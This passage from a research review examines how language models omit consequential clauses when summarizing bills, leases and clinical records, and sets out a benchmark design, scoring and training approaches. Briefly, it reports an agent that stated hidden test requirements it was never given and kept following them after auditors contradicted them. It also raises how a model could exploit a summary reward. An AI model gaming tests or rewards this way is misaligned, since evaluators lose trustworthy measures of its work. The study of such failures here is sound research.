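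We also don't know whether the signal is still detectable in long texts. The test used at most 3,500 characters of each source, less than 0.4% of the House bill. The score is also an average over the whole summary. If the sentence about the 60 days took up 20 tokens of a 400-token summary and nothing else changed, the average change would fall from 0.25 to 0.0125 (0.25 × 20 ÷ 400), almost the same as for the vague summary.

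### Learning importance from experts' summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to find the facts that matter, a question COVERAGE-TRACE leaves open. The study used 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had summarized before LLMs were widely used. GPT-5-mini labeled each of 2.9 million sentences in the patients' records by whether the clinician's summary reflected it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict those labels.

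To check a new summary, the small model ranks every sentence in the record by importance. An LLM then checks whether the summary covers the top 100, and the system reports any that are missing as possible omissions.

The small model picked out the sentences that clinicians had used with an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini when asked directly. That lead is small, and the labels are imperfect because GPT-5-mini's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians (kappas of 0.45 and 0.41).

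A review by two other clinicians is stronger evidence. They examined the top ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had suggested each omission. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions, compared with 33.2% for a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions and 6.8% of the other system's. However, the clinicians also read an LLM's short explanation of each suggestion, and the review included no control items to show how often they would confirm a false one.

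OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Having an LLM score every sentence cost about six times as much. OmitEHR's cost barely rises with longer records, because its LLM checks at most 100 sentences.

That limit causes some misses because the top 100 included, on average, only 52% of the sentences labeled important, and the rest never reached the check. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the system's warnings were right, but not how many omissions it missed.

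A legal version could learn from BillSum's federal bills and their official summaries. It would probably become good at recognizing which kinds of provision usually appear in a summary, but it would also learn to overlook whatever those summaries omit, and a rider may resemble nothing in its training data. Leases are more promising because they are so alike, but a firm would need enough old summaries written for the same kind of client, since a model trained on summaries for landlords would learn landlords' priorities.

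### What should carry over to bills and contracts

Models probably also have trouble noticing omissions in legal text. Researchers have found this problem in poems, code, answer keys and clinical notes, and the explanation isn't specific to any of them. A model judge given a contract and its summary and asked only "Is anything important missing?" is unlikely to be much use. Specific questions should help here too, and GAVEL already provides graders with a checklist for court cases. The summarizer could also get the same checklist before it writes.

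The difficult part is listing the clauses that a summary should include. In Chen and colleagues' study of answer keys, models were much better at judging whether a given word belonged in a set than at listing the set. For models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Reasoning closed this gap for GPT-5.1 when the prompt stated a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", but whether a clause "could change a bakery owner's mind" is not such a simple rule.

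Clinicians also have a fairly settled idea of what a note should contain, and the pipeline had only about 38 facts to check per consultation. There is no standard list for an omnibus bill, and the number of facts is far larger. Suppose the House bill contains five facts per section, or 1,675 in all, and each has the same independent chance of causing a false alarm as in the clinical test. The share of good summaries that the pipeline would flag is then:

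1 − (1 − 0.027)^(1,675 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.70

Readers would soon ignore a warning that appears on 70% of good summaries. The severity grading would have to be much stricter for bills, but a stricter grader is more likely to dismiss a rider.

A checker can also miss important facts that appear in no single clause because they depend on defined terms and cross-references. For example, the bakery can leave if the service is down for more than 48 hours, but a definition and an exception elsewhere in the contract make that right nearly worthless. A model that lists facts clause by clause would list the right but not these limits. If the summary does the same, the checker marks the right as covered and passes a misleading summary.

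COVERAGE-TRACE would have trouble with this example too. Changing "48 hours" to "24 hours" tests whether the summary reports the number, not the exception. Contracts also tend to repeat important terms. If a price appears in both the main text and a schedule, changing it in one place leaves the original in the other, so the summary's likelihood may barely change.

Models tend to rate similar content as important, so a checker may omit from its list the same rider that the summarizer omitted, or grade it as peripheral. For contracts, a fixed list of clause types, like the 22 that Tsai and colleagues compiled for shopping sites, reduces this risk. For an omnibus bill, software could require at least one entry for every section. Even then, the entry for section 43201 might mention the $500 million but not the moratorium, and a summary with the same gap would pass.

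## How should a benchmark for consequential clauses be built?

Researchers have tried most of the parts that a benchmark for consequential clauses needs, but in separate studies and mostly on medical material, court cases or everyday questions. The design here combines those parts and adds a new measure of prominence. Nobody has run the combined benchmark.

### Where the test clauses come from

The simplest way to know which clause a summary should report is to plant it. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) did this with facts in *Summary of a Haystack*. They used models to generate sets of documents, each with about 100 documents on one topic and about 93,000 tokens, and planted each fact in at least five documents. Ten models then wrote bullet-point answers to queries such as what the students in the documents say about managing stress. But the query named the subject and the prompt gave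 the number of bullet points, so the models had to do much less selecting than someone summarizing a whole bill. The scoring also gave every fact equal weight.

Planted clauses can stand out because their style or numbering doesn't match the rest of the document. If a summary reports a clause for that reason, the benchmark will overstate the model's ability. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, found over 99% of random sentences hidden in long inputs and could even flag ones that seemed out of place. Some oddness is realistic, since a limit on state AI laws is out of place in a tax bill. To remove the rest, researchers can copy clauses from real documents of the same kind and adjust the defined terms and cross-references. Karkehabadi and colleagues require their edits to change the meaning, keep the form of the surrounding text, and stay grammatical and plausible,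 and planted clauses should meet the same requirements. Lawyers can then try to pick the planted clause out of five candidates. If they are right much more than 20% of the time, the clause is too easy to spot.

Another risk is that skill with planted items does not carry over to other review work. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports that extra contract training, which included 557 reviews and 34 types of problem, improved the model's drafting but not its coverage of the review points from the official commentary, which stressed consequences specific to startups.

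Real clauses that later caused controversy, such as the AI moratorium, avoid the problem of unnatural text and come with evidence that they mattered, such as Greene's statement about her vote. Their weakness is *contamination*, which is overlap between a model's training data and the test. The training data of a model trained after June 2025 probably includes news about the moratorium, so the model may mention it from memory. The sample is also biased, because it includes only clauses that somebody eventually noticed.

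The remaining option is to have experts rank the clauses in unaltered documents. Lawyers only partly agree about what matters in a lease, and the work is slow. Dou and colleagues report that each expert summary in their collection of court cases took one to four hours to write, and that they spent another 160 hours on human annotations to check their automatic graders.

| Source of clauses | Best use | Main weakness | Partial remedy |
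|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by researchers | Measuring what causes an omission | Unnatural text | Copy real clauses and test whether lawyers can spot them |
| Later controversial | Checking results on real cases | News coverage in training data | Use new documents and altered versions |
| Ranked by experts | Finding clauses nobody has publicized | Disagreement and cost | Use several experts on a small set |

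A benchmark could use planted clauses for most of its comparisons and the other two to check them. If a model's summaries reported 90% of the planted clauses but only 50% of the clauses experts ranked highest, the planted clauses would probably be too easy.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

New documents are the obvious protection against contamination, and Dou and colleagues chose mostly recent court cases for that reason. This protection is lost as developers train newer models. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common tests for contamination: comparing scores on items from before and after a model's training cutoff, and rewriting items to see whether scores fall.

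Rewriting test items detects some contamination but does little to prevent it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites work in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test items reached the level of GPT-4. It also distinguishes a direct leak of the test from a *derivative* one, in which only the test's source material is in the training data. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents only the direct kind, and the moratorium is an example of the derivative kind.

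Direct leaks seem to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had only their first stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Given a few examples, some models wrote out other complete test questions with their answers. The paper proposes a corrected score that marks every leaked item wrong but keeps it in the total. If a model reported 80 of 100 clauses, and 10 of those 80 had leaked, its corrected score would be 70%.

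Bills allow a more direct check. Researchers can delete the moratorium from the House bill and ask for a summary. If the summary still mentions the moratorium, that almost certainly comes from the model's memory. They can also change ten years to seven and see which number the summary gives. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar failure in a recent audit. In 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. It kept following them even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

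### The same document with and without the clause

It is better to use one lease and change one thing than to compare two different leases, because that comparison can't show why a summary of one left something out. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) took this approach with 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator during a power cut. It kept the question and the facts the same and changed only the assistant's stored notes about the user. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite leave out a critical fact in 64% of its answers, up from 16%.

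For contracts and bills, each document needs three versions. The first has no consequential clause, the second has one, and the third has a harmless clause of about the same length in the same place. In the bakery's lease, the last two might be:

> The landlord may end this lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building.

> The landlord may change the name on the front door if it sells the building.

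If a model reports both clauses equally often, something other than their consequences determines what it reports. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely when evidence is missing, uses the same kind of control. In one task, the status of the latest backup is critical and the display name of the team that owns the system is irrelevant.

The control version of each document, with no clause planted, shows how often a model raises false alarms. A model that flagged every clause as a serious risk would catch all the planted ones, but it would also frighten people with ordinary leases. Experts have to read the control documents first, because a real lease may already contain a dangerous clause.

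The choice of control can change a study's conclusion. In Cahyono's experiment, models wrote notes after a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and bad with numbers. Four of the five models omitted critical facts more often than they did with no earlier chat. When the control was instead the same chat without that remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Researchers can then vary the conditions:

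| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Position of the clause | Five points from the first page to the last |
| Document length | 20, 100 and 500 pages |
| Summary length | 50, 200 and 800 words |
| Wording | Plain, densely legal, or described as standard |
| Reader named in the prompt | Nobody, the tenant, or the landlord |

Testing every combination would take 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 405 conditions. Changing one setting at a time from a single baseline would take only 13, but would miss effects that depend on two settings at once. For instance, position may matter only in long documents. Testing every combination of position and document length adds eight conditions, for a total of 21.

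A benchmark should set a word limit and check that models keep to it, because the effect of summary length can be mistaken for the effect of something else. When Cahyono pooled the results from his five models, notes about the user made answers omit a critical fact 14 percentage points more often, but only 3 points more often when he compared answers of the same length. Most of the increase came from answers being shorter. Document length also matters, because a 200-word summary compresses 500 pages far more than 20. Some runs should allow longer summaries for longer documents, to separate the difficulty of a long text from a lack of space.

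Finally, the benchmark needs a control to distinguish omitting a clause from failing to understand it. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin counts an omission only if the model reported the same emergency when asked for all significant findings, so an inability to recognize the emergency can't explain the omissions.

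For a lease, the benchmark can ask the model separately, "Can the landlord end this lease early?" A model that answers correctly but omits the clause from its summary has trouble selecting what to report, while one that also gets the answer wrong has trouble reading the lease. The main surfacing rate should count both as failures, since neither summary tells the tenant about the clause.

### Scoring one clause in four steps

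A yes-or-no score for whether a summary mentions the clause would hide most of what matters. A better scale asks four questions in order:

| Step | Question | Invented example from the bakery's lease |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | Does the summary refer to the clause? | "The lease covers what happens if the building is sold." |
| 2. Effect | Does it state the effect correctly? | "Other terms cover signs, deliveries, insurance, repairs and the landlord's right to end the lease on 60 days' notice after a sale." |
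| 3. Prominence | Would a reader notice it? | "The landlord can end the lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building." (second sentence of the summary) |
| 4. Decision | Do readers act differently? | More owners refuse to sign or ask for compensation |

A clause counts as surfaced if the summary reaches step 3. Graders can judge the first three steps from a single summary, but judging the fourth requires an experiment with readers.

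A grading model can check the first two steps by trying to answer questions from the summary alone. In *LongSumEval* (2026), the model must answer "unanswerable" if the summary lacks the information. A summary that reaches only step 1 would fail the question "How much notice must the landlord give after a sale?"

Graders should also record why a summary failed on a clause. *Beyond Omission* (2026), a test of answers in English and Bengali, scores each critical item 1, 0.5 or 0, and labels the zeros as omitted, incorrect, insufficient or no answer. A response that contradicts an item scores 0 for it even if the correct statement also appears. In one example, a user's files suddenly won't open, and a model's Bengali response fails to tell the user to disconnect the computer and gives advice that could destroy evidence. A check for omissions alone would catch only the missing instruction to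 disconnect. Similarly, a lease summary that wrongly says "The lease continues if the building is sold" needs a different label from one that omits the clause, because false reassurance can do more harm than saying nothing.

Prominence is the least developed step. One possible rule is that the effect must have its own sentence in the first third of the summary. Researchers would have to test this rule on people, for example by showing them a summary of a lease for a minute and then asking from memory whether the lease can end early. If people remember the clause just as well from the middle of a list, the rule is too strict.

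Software should calculate the result from the separate grades. In *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, the grader marked each critical action as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and also gave each response a label. It labeled 329 responses as having addressed every critical action, but it had marked at least one action as a miss in 98 of them.

### Giving consequential clauses more weight

A bill or contract has many provisions, so a benchmark also needs a score for the whole summary. *Consequence-weighted recall* is:

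weighted recall = sum of the weights of the reported clauses ÷ sum of the weights of all clauses

Suppose a document has 40 provisions. One has a weight of 60 and the other 39 each have a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 99.

| Summary | Provisions reported | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minor | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | 30 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.30 |
| B | The major one and 9 minor | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 69 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.70 |

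The weights reverse the ranking. For the strictest version, "reported" should mean surfaced, so that a passing mention of the major provision earns nothing.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use the same formula to score long answers such as biographies. A model gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its relevance to the question and one for its importance to the topic. The researchers rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them. They found that models cover a few highly important facts better than the full set of relevant ones.

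Their scale is too narrow for a document with one dominant clause. If both ratings count equally, the largest possible weight is 2 and the smallest above zero is 0.25, a ratio of eight to one. Summary A, which missed the major provision, would still score 0.64 to summary B's 0.36. Rating the minor provisions at the bottom of both scales would put summary B ahead, but those provisions would then have zero weight.

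A benchmark can also weight some items more heavily by accident. GAVEL, the court case benchmark by Dou and colleagues, pools all the values in its checklist. If a case has ten values for one item and one for another, the first item counts ten times as much, regardless of which matters more.

The weights are open to dispute. They could come from expected losses, lawyers' comparisons of clauses, the number of readers who change their decision after learning of a clause, or severity grades. Fox and colleagues used severity grades, taking the lower one where two graders disagreed. Whatever the source, it helps to check how much the result depends on the exact weights. In the example, summary B wins whenever the major provision's weight is above 21, so an expert who sets it at 60 and one who sets it at 200 would pick the same summary. If another expert sets it at 15, the benchmark should report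 that the ranking depends on whose weights it uses.

Annotators can rightly disagree about which clauses matter most. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to judge summaries written for the volunteers' own questions. They note that agreement between annotators is a poor sign of quality in such a test, because people with different needs should prefer different summaries. A tenant's lawyer and a landlord's lawyer should therefore produce separate sets of weights. If two lawyers who both advise the tenant disagree, the right weights are uncertain, and the benchmark should show the score under each lawyer's weights instead of averaging them.

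Weighted recall doesn't penalize false alarms. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups, gives penalties negative weights. An answer that meets two requirements worth 3 and 2 but triggers a penalty of 2 scores (3 + 2 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6. For legal summaries, reporting the false alarm rate separately is clearer, because a score of 0.6 could result from one missed clause or several needless warnings.

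Before using any score, researchers should test it on summaries they have deliberately altered. When Cachola and colleagues rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time, ROUGE and other measures of word overlap tended to fall as the summaries became more complete. Deleting the sentence about the sale clause should lower a usable score sharply, while deleting the one about the sign should barely change it.

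### How many documents are enough?

Suppose a model surfaces a clause in 90% of documents when it is near the front, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 75% when it is near the back. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. That chance is called *power*. With different documents in each condition, a standard approximation gives the number needed per condition:

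n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.75:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 97

So each condition needs about 97 documents. Detecting a fall half as large, from 90% to 82.5%, would take about 327.

Testing each document with the clause in both positions can reduce the number of summaries needed. Suppose that moving the clause to the back removes it from the summaries of 18% of the documents and adds it to the summaries of 3%. That is still a fall of 15 percentage points, but about 71 documents, each used twice, would be enough to detect it. The saving depends on how similar the two results for each document are. If they were unrelated, the researchers would need about 103 documents, and pairing would save no summaries.

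Paired results need a paired test such as McNemar's, which ignores documents whose result stayed the same and checks whether the changes lean in one direction. With 100 documents in this example, 18 would lose the clause and 3 would gain it. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.15% of the time. Shin used the exact version of this test to compare instructions.

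The formula counts documents rather than clauses because a model that struggles with one contract may miss many items in it. Chen and colleagues describe ContractScrub as having 3,014 items, but these come from only 44 contracts. Ninety-seven clauses planted in five leases would be much weaker evidence than one clause in each of 97 leases. Cahyono handles repeated answers by averaging them within each scenario, then resampling whole scenarios to calculate the margin of error.

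At 97 documents per condition, the 21 conditions described earlier require 2,037 summaries for each model and create 20 comparisons with the baseline. If those comparisons were independent and nothing had any effect, at least one would have a 64% chance of looking significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). Researchers should therefore publish which comparison is their main one before collecting results, just as IatroBench pre-registered its plans.

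### Graders and a human baseline

Graders should see the summary and the correct effect of the clause, but not which model wrote the summary or where the clause appeared in the document. Cahyono's two model judges worked this way and did not know which notes the assistant had. An item counted as missing only if both judges marked it absent. They agreed on 82% of critical items, so requiring both judges probably undercounts omissions somewhat. Agreement was much lower on whether an answer indicated that something had been left out, with a kappa of 0.25. A benchmark should therefore report agreement separately for each step of the surfacing scale.

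Models can do much of the grading cheaply. In *Summary of a Haystack*, people's scores for whether a summary covered each planted fact correlated with one another at 0.77 on average, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.72. Grading 200 summaries cost $325 with people and $6.90 with GPT-4o. The grader in this design is given the clause and its effect, so it doesn't have to work out what the summary should include. People should still grade a random sample, with extra attention to prominence.

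A surfacing rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. Laban and colleagues had two people write ten summaries in two-hour sessions. The writers saw only the relevant documents, about 15,000 tokens instead of 100,000. They scored 56.1 on a measure that combined coverage with correct citations, and the best model given the same documents scored 44.6. On coverage alone, however, people scored 74.5 and three models did better, with Claude 3 Opus reaching 81.4. People led on the combined score because they cited sources better, so their lead isn't evidence that they leave out less.

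For contracts, the baseline should come from lawyers who get the same prompt, documents and word limit as the models, and who don't know that anyone has planted a clause. The benchmark should also report how long the lawyers had, because lawyers given 20 minutes and lawyers given a day would set different baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A clause benchmark should report all of these. Small baselines are also imprecise. If lawyers reported the clause for 18 of 20 documents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

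### Would the reader decide differently?

The most direct way to test whether a clause is consequential is to watch people decide. Researchers could randomly assign small-business owners to read a summary of the bakery's lease with the sale clause or the same summary without it. Everyone would then choose whether to sign, negotiate or refuse. The measure is:

decision effect = share who would sign without the clause − share who would sign with it

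If 80% of people would sign without seeing the clause and 50% would sign after seeing it, the effect is 30 percentage points. By the earlier formula, detecting that effect takes about 36 people per group. A third group could see the clause in the middle of a list, which would show whether prominence affects decisions as well as memory.

Earlier work has judged texts by the decisions they lead to. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) scored market reports by how well retail investors and AI agents traded when the report was all they had. Trades can be judged by later prices, but decisions about contracts have no comparable standard, since an owner can reasonably sign a risky lease if the rent is low enough. A test for contracts should therefore measure whether decisions change rather than whether they are right.

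Using models as readers would be much cheaper. Cahyono cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that calls a fact critical if removing it reverses a reader model's decision. But in Cahyono's own test, where GPT-6 Luna read the assistants' answers and stated a plan, 20–23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed under every condition, even when most of the critical facts were missing. Cahyono's explanation is that a capable reader fills the gaps from its own knowledge, such as the fact that generators give off carbon monoxide.

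A model standing in for a human reader might be more useful for contracts, because it can't already have learned that a particular landlord may end the lease on 60 days' notice. But it might infer such a clause because many leases have one, and reject a lease that a baker would sign. A study with real readers would first have to show whether the model's decisions change when theirs do.

### How the closest benchmarks differ

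None of the existing benchmarks combines long legal documents, ordinary summaries, matched versions and weights for consequence.

| Source | What models do | Matched versions | How importance counts | Main difference from this design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Summarize about 100 generated documents | Document order only | All facts equal | The query names the subject |
| Dou and colleagues | Summarize real court cases | No | No weights for consequence | The prompt defines the checklist |
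| Jafari and colleagues | Write long answers | No | Ratings of relevance and salience | No document to summarize |
| Shin | Report findings in short cases and images | Instructions change | Emergencies only | No long texts |
| *IatroBench* | Answer medical questions | Not its scoring method | Harm from omissions, 0 to 4 | No document to summarize |
| Cahyono | Answer everyday questions | Notes about the user change | Critical or optional | No long texts |

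Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted flaws in real contracts, which is closer in subject, but their models were looking for errors.

A first version could be much smaller than the full design. Researchers could take 100 recent leases, make the three versions of each, and ask for two 200-word summaries of every version, one for the tenant and one for the landlord, for a total of 600 summaries per model. If a model reported the clause for 80% of tenants, the margin of error would be about eight points.

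## How can models be prompted and trained to flag high-impact clauses?

To avoid relying on a summary to include the consequential clauses, a program can go through the document clause by clause, decide which clauses deserve a warning, and print the warnings beside an ordinary summary. This needs no training, only several prompts and some simple software. Published systems have used some form of each step, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on riders.

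### A pipeline that goes through every clause

The program first lists every operative provision, meaning every passage that creates, removes or limits a right, duty, power or payment. An entry for the bakery's lease might read, "Landlord may end lease; 60 days' notice; only if it sells the building; clause 14.2." The program should require an entry for every numbered subsection, not just every section, so that a clause like the moratorium gets its own. Ordinary software can check that every subsection has one. *ContractNerd* (2025), a tool for leases and employment contracts that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, similarly tells its model to quote each clause exactly, never combine clauses, and keep all numbers and names. The check doesn't catch a missing provision when one paragraph contains two, because a single entry satisfies it.

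Next, the program fills in definitions and cross-references. *ContraVis* (2026) links the paragraphs of a contract by searching for patterns such as "Section 3.2", which takes almost no computation. This search misses a clause that begins "Notwithstanding anything else in this agreement", because such a clause can limit every other clause without naming any of them.

A model can search for high-impact clauses itself and revise its first answer. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nondisclosure agreements. The improved system was 3.6 points more accurate than one that relied on keyword search, but only 1.1 points more accurate than a model that received the whole contract. On a second set of contracts, the gains were 3.7 and 2.4 points. The system left about three quarters of the available corrections unused, and some of its repairs turned right answers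 into wrong ones. For a short contract, including the full text in every prompt is probably simpler. But checking a 16,000-token contract for 100 clauses, with one prompt per clause, means processing 1.6 million tokens.

The third step compares each provision with what would apply without it, which for a contract is a standard form. Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi (2024) developed a method for this at JPMorgan Chase, described in *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison*. Corbo (2026) explains in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that the method splits each template clause into single ideas and asks a model whether the contract implies each one. This finds missing protections, like the waiver that the casino contract lacked. The method can also check the contract's clauses against the template, which finds additions, like the bakery's personal guarantee.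 Narendra and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.46% on a private dataset, but judging whether a difference matters is harder than finding it.

The result also depends on the choice of standard form. If a landlords' association wrote the standard lease, it may already contain the sale clause, in which case the clause won't stand out. For a bill, the natural comparison is current law, so the software has to find every statute that the bill amends. The AI moratorium would show up clearly because it would bar states from regulating AI, which current law allows.

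ContractNerd also compares clauses with local law. It defines a high-risk clause as one that clearly violates the law in common situations, and a low-risk clause as one that is generally compliant and enforceable. Under these definitions, the landlord's right to end the lease is low risk if it is lawful, even though it could cost the bakery $90,000. A lawful clause can be more dangerous than an unlawful one because a court may refuse to enforce the unlawful one. A flagger needs separate ratings for whether a clause is valid and how much it could cost the reader.

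The program then ranks the provisions for a named reader. The prompt should include the facts that determine how much each provision matters to that reader, such as the $90,000 of fittings that have to stay behind. One reviewer of ContractNerd's output suggested a switch between landlord and tenant. A Bradley-Terry model can turn a language model's comparisons of a few clauses at a time into a ranking, as with the lawyers' judgments of leases. The ranking will be wrong if the reader leaves out an important fact. It also needs a minimum threshold so that a harmless lease produces no flags.

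Finally, the program prints a few flags, each with the clause's effect and its exact words:

> The landlord can end your lease if it sells the building. You would have 60 days to leave and could lose the $90,000 you spent on fittings.
>
> Clause 14.2: "The landlord may end this lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building."

Software can confirm that the quotation matches the contract, but only a reader or another model can judge whether the explanation is right. Printing the quotation and explanation together makes that judgment easier. One of four lawyers interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) described checking an answer by comparing each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. A final scroll through the whole contract to look for omissions also came up in the interviews, and quotations can't replace that step.

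Suppose a contract has 100 clauses of 160 tokens each. These are rough costs:

| Step | Work | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| List provisions | One reading and a written list | 20,000 |
| Fill in references | Mostly ordinary software | Close to 0 |
| Compare with a standard form | 100 comparisons of 1,000 tokens | 100,000 |
| Rank for the reader | 500 comparisons of 400 tokens | 200,000 |
| Print flags | A few sentences | Under 1,000 |

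The total is about 320,000 tokens, 20 times as many as reading the contract once. Dropping every clause that matches the standard form before ranking the rest would save many tokens, but it would also remove standard clauses that a first-time reader doesn't expect.

### Asking one question instead

A prompt probably works better if it describes the decision the tenant faces: "I run a bakery and have spent $90,000 on fittings. Which clauses might make me refuse to sign? Name up to five, or none." A simpler prompt, such as "What is the most important clause in this lease?", may well return the rent, which the tenant already knows. Asking for the most surprising clause could return an odd but harmless one, such as a rule about the color of the awning.

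Some evidence suggests that a direct question helps. In Trienes and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with experts much more when it rated topics than when it chose what to keep in a summary. But no published test seems to compare these questions with each other, or with a full pipeline, on legal documents.

In the nearest comparison, *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to identify risks in a contract, a second to revise it and a third to check the revision. With Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, a small older model, in all three roles, the system resolved 84.21% of the known risks, while a single prompt resolved 70.81%. A single model that repeatedly criticized and revised its own work resolved 79.56%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without dividing the work among three roles. GPT-5 graded the results. A model can notice a risk without resolving it, so these figures don't show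 how many risks each method would have flagged.

In a blind comparison on 26 lease clauses, one contract expert and five other reviewers preferred ContractNerd overall to goHeather, a commercial tool. But ContractNerd's researchers had chosen the clauses, so neither tool had to find them in a lease.

A well-worded question is a sensible first attempt for a short contract because it takes little effort. A pipeline is easier to justify for an omnibus bill, where a model answering one question can skip hundreds of sections without any sign that it did.

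### Learning from expert rankings

Supervised learning adjusts a model to reproduce answers that people have given. For ranking clauses, the training data can be pairs in which an expert has marked one clause as more important. The model gives each clause a score, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the more important clause − score of the other)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the model scores the sale clause at 1 and the late fee at 0, it gives the expert's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with each clause's strength equal to e raised to its score.

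Training has helped with narrow yes-or-no judgments. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) worked with the utility Con Edison to predict which contract revisions it would find unacceptable. A Llama model with similar past revisions in its prompt correctly classified 65.7% of 430 real revisions, slightly below the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every revision acceptable. A trained classifier got 84.7% right.

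The classifier's score is probably too high. Topollai and colleagues trained it on about 27,000 synthetic revisions that a model had generated from roughly 400 real examples. They used real revisions to filter out doubtful synthetic ones, so the test revisions were not entirely new to the system. The labels were also rough, because any revision that somebody later edited counted as unacceptable.

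It is harder to teach a model to list risks that nobody has named. Contract training did not improve *XLaw-JP-27B*'s coverage of the official commentary, possibly because of its training examples. The model wrote them itself with the commentary as a private reference, and in a first version, 229 of 300 answers revealed that the model had seen it. The researchers discarded that version, but it shows how easily a model can learn to sound like an expert reviewer without learning to find what the expert found. Training a model on existing summaries, as OmitEHR did with hospital records, also teaches it to leave out what those summaries leave out.

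### Rewarding a model for the clauses it reports

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model answer for every document. The model writes several summaries, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each summary competes with others of the same document:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

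If a model mentions a rider in only 2% of its summaries and writes them in groups of eight, there is a 15% chance that any summary in a group mentions it (1 − 0.98⁸). In the other 85% of groups, training rewards differences unrelated to the rider. It therefore makes sense to train first on supervised examples that report riders, so that some summaries in later groups mention them.

The reward can come from a checklist, or rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form, which is a weighted sum of the scores on each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that checklists clearly outperformed rewards based on a judge's overall rating.

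In law, the best evidence comes from *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which developed rubrics for Chinese legal answers and used them to train a reward model. One rubric covers whether an answer includes the relevant people, facts, statutes and decisions. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five legal tasks from 60.62 after supervised training to 66.66. When the reward depended only on the correct final answer, the score was 60.86. The tasks mostly tested whether the model reached the right statute, charge or sentence, so the gain doesn't show that the model left out fewer facts.

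*Autorubric* (2026) used checklists written by experts to train a model to follow complex instructions. The model's average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became 33% shorter. The paper also used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model, which tends to inflate the result. Still, satisfying more of a checklist in fewer words is encouraging.

Adding up points can hide important differences between summaries. If a personal guarantee is worth three points and three minor clauses are worth one each, a summary that reports only the guarantee scores the same as one that reports only the minor clauses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates quality from the pattern of items an answer satisfies. This improved scores by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO.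 It also lets the grader check only some of the items, which reduces the number of calls to the judge for long checklists.

### How a model could exploit the reward

A reward for flagging clauses could look like this:

reward = surfaced weight ÷ total weight − 0.1 × false flags − 0.1 × words ÷ 200

The first term is weighted coverage, the second penalizes false alarms and the third penalizes length. *SUMONE* (2026) uses a similar reward for summaries of an AI agent's past work, adding recall and precision and subtracting a penalty for length. Without that penalty, the model could score well by preserving most of the original.

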